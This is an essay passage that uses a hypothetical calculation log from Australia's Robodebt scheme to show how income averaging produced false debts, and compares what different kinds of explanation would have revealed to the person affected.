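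Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit was $500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. These benefit rates are invented. The log might read:

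```
1  read income for the year              -> 26,000
2  divide(26000, 26)                     -> 1,000 a fortnight
3  read income reported, fortnight 14    -> 0
4  subtract(1000, 0)                     -> 1,000 unreported
5  0.5 × (1000 − 100)                    -> 450 overpaid
   (steps 3 to 5 repeat for fortnights 15 to 26)
6  multiply(450, 13)                     -> debt of 5,850
```

The woman owed nothing, because she had no income in the fortnights when she claimed. The $1,000 in line 2 is an amount she didn't earn in any fortnight. Yet every number in the log follows from the ones before it, and an auditor could trace the debt to a genuine tax record. The log would also pass a perturbation test, because a different income for the year would have produced a different debt.

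Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, explains in *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time hours, or of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The inquiry found that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful.

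The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

A lawyer who knew the rules on income could have found the fault in line 2 of the log. The woman herself could have found it too if somebody had put that line into words, such as "We divided your income for the year equally between 26 fortnights." That sentence is short and describes the procedure actually applied, and it would have prompted her to reply that she had earned nothing since December.

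The other kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would have helped her less. The government could truthfully have told her that she would have had no debt if she had earned $2,600 or less that year, since that averages to $100 a fortnight. She would have learned how the result depended on her income, but not that the calculation had moved half of her earnings into months when she had no job.

She would not have learned from either explanation how an unlawful method came into use. The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. That evidence came from witnesses and government papers. The government produced more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's preface. A file of the kind Kroll describes should have included the legal advice from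 the start, although somebody would still have had to act on it.
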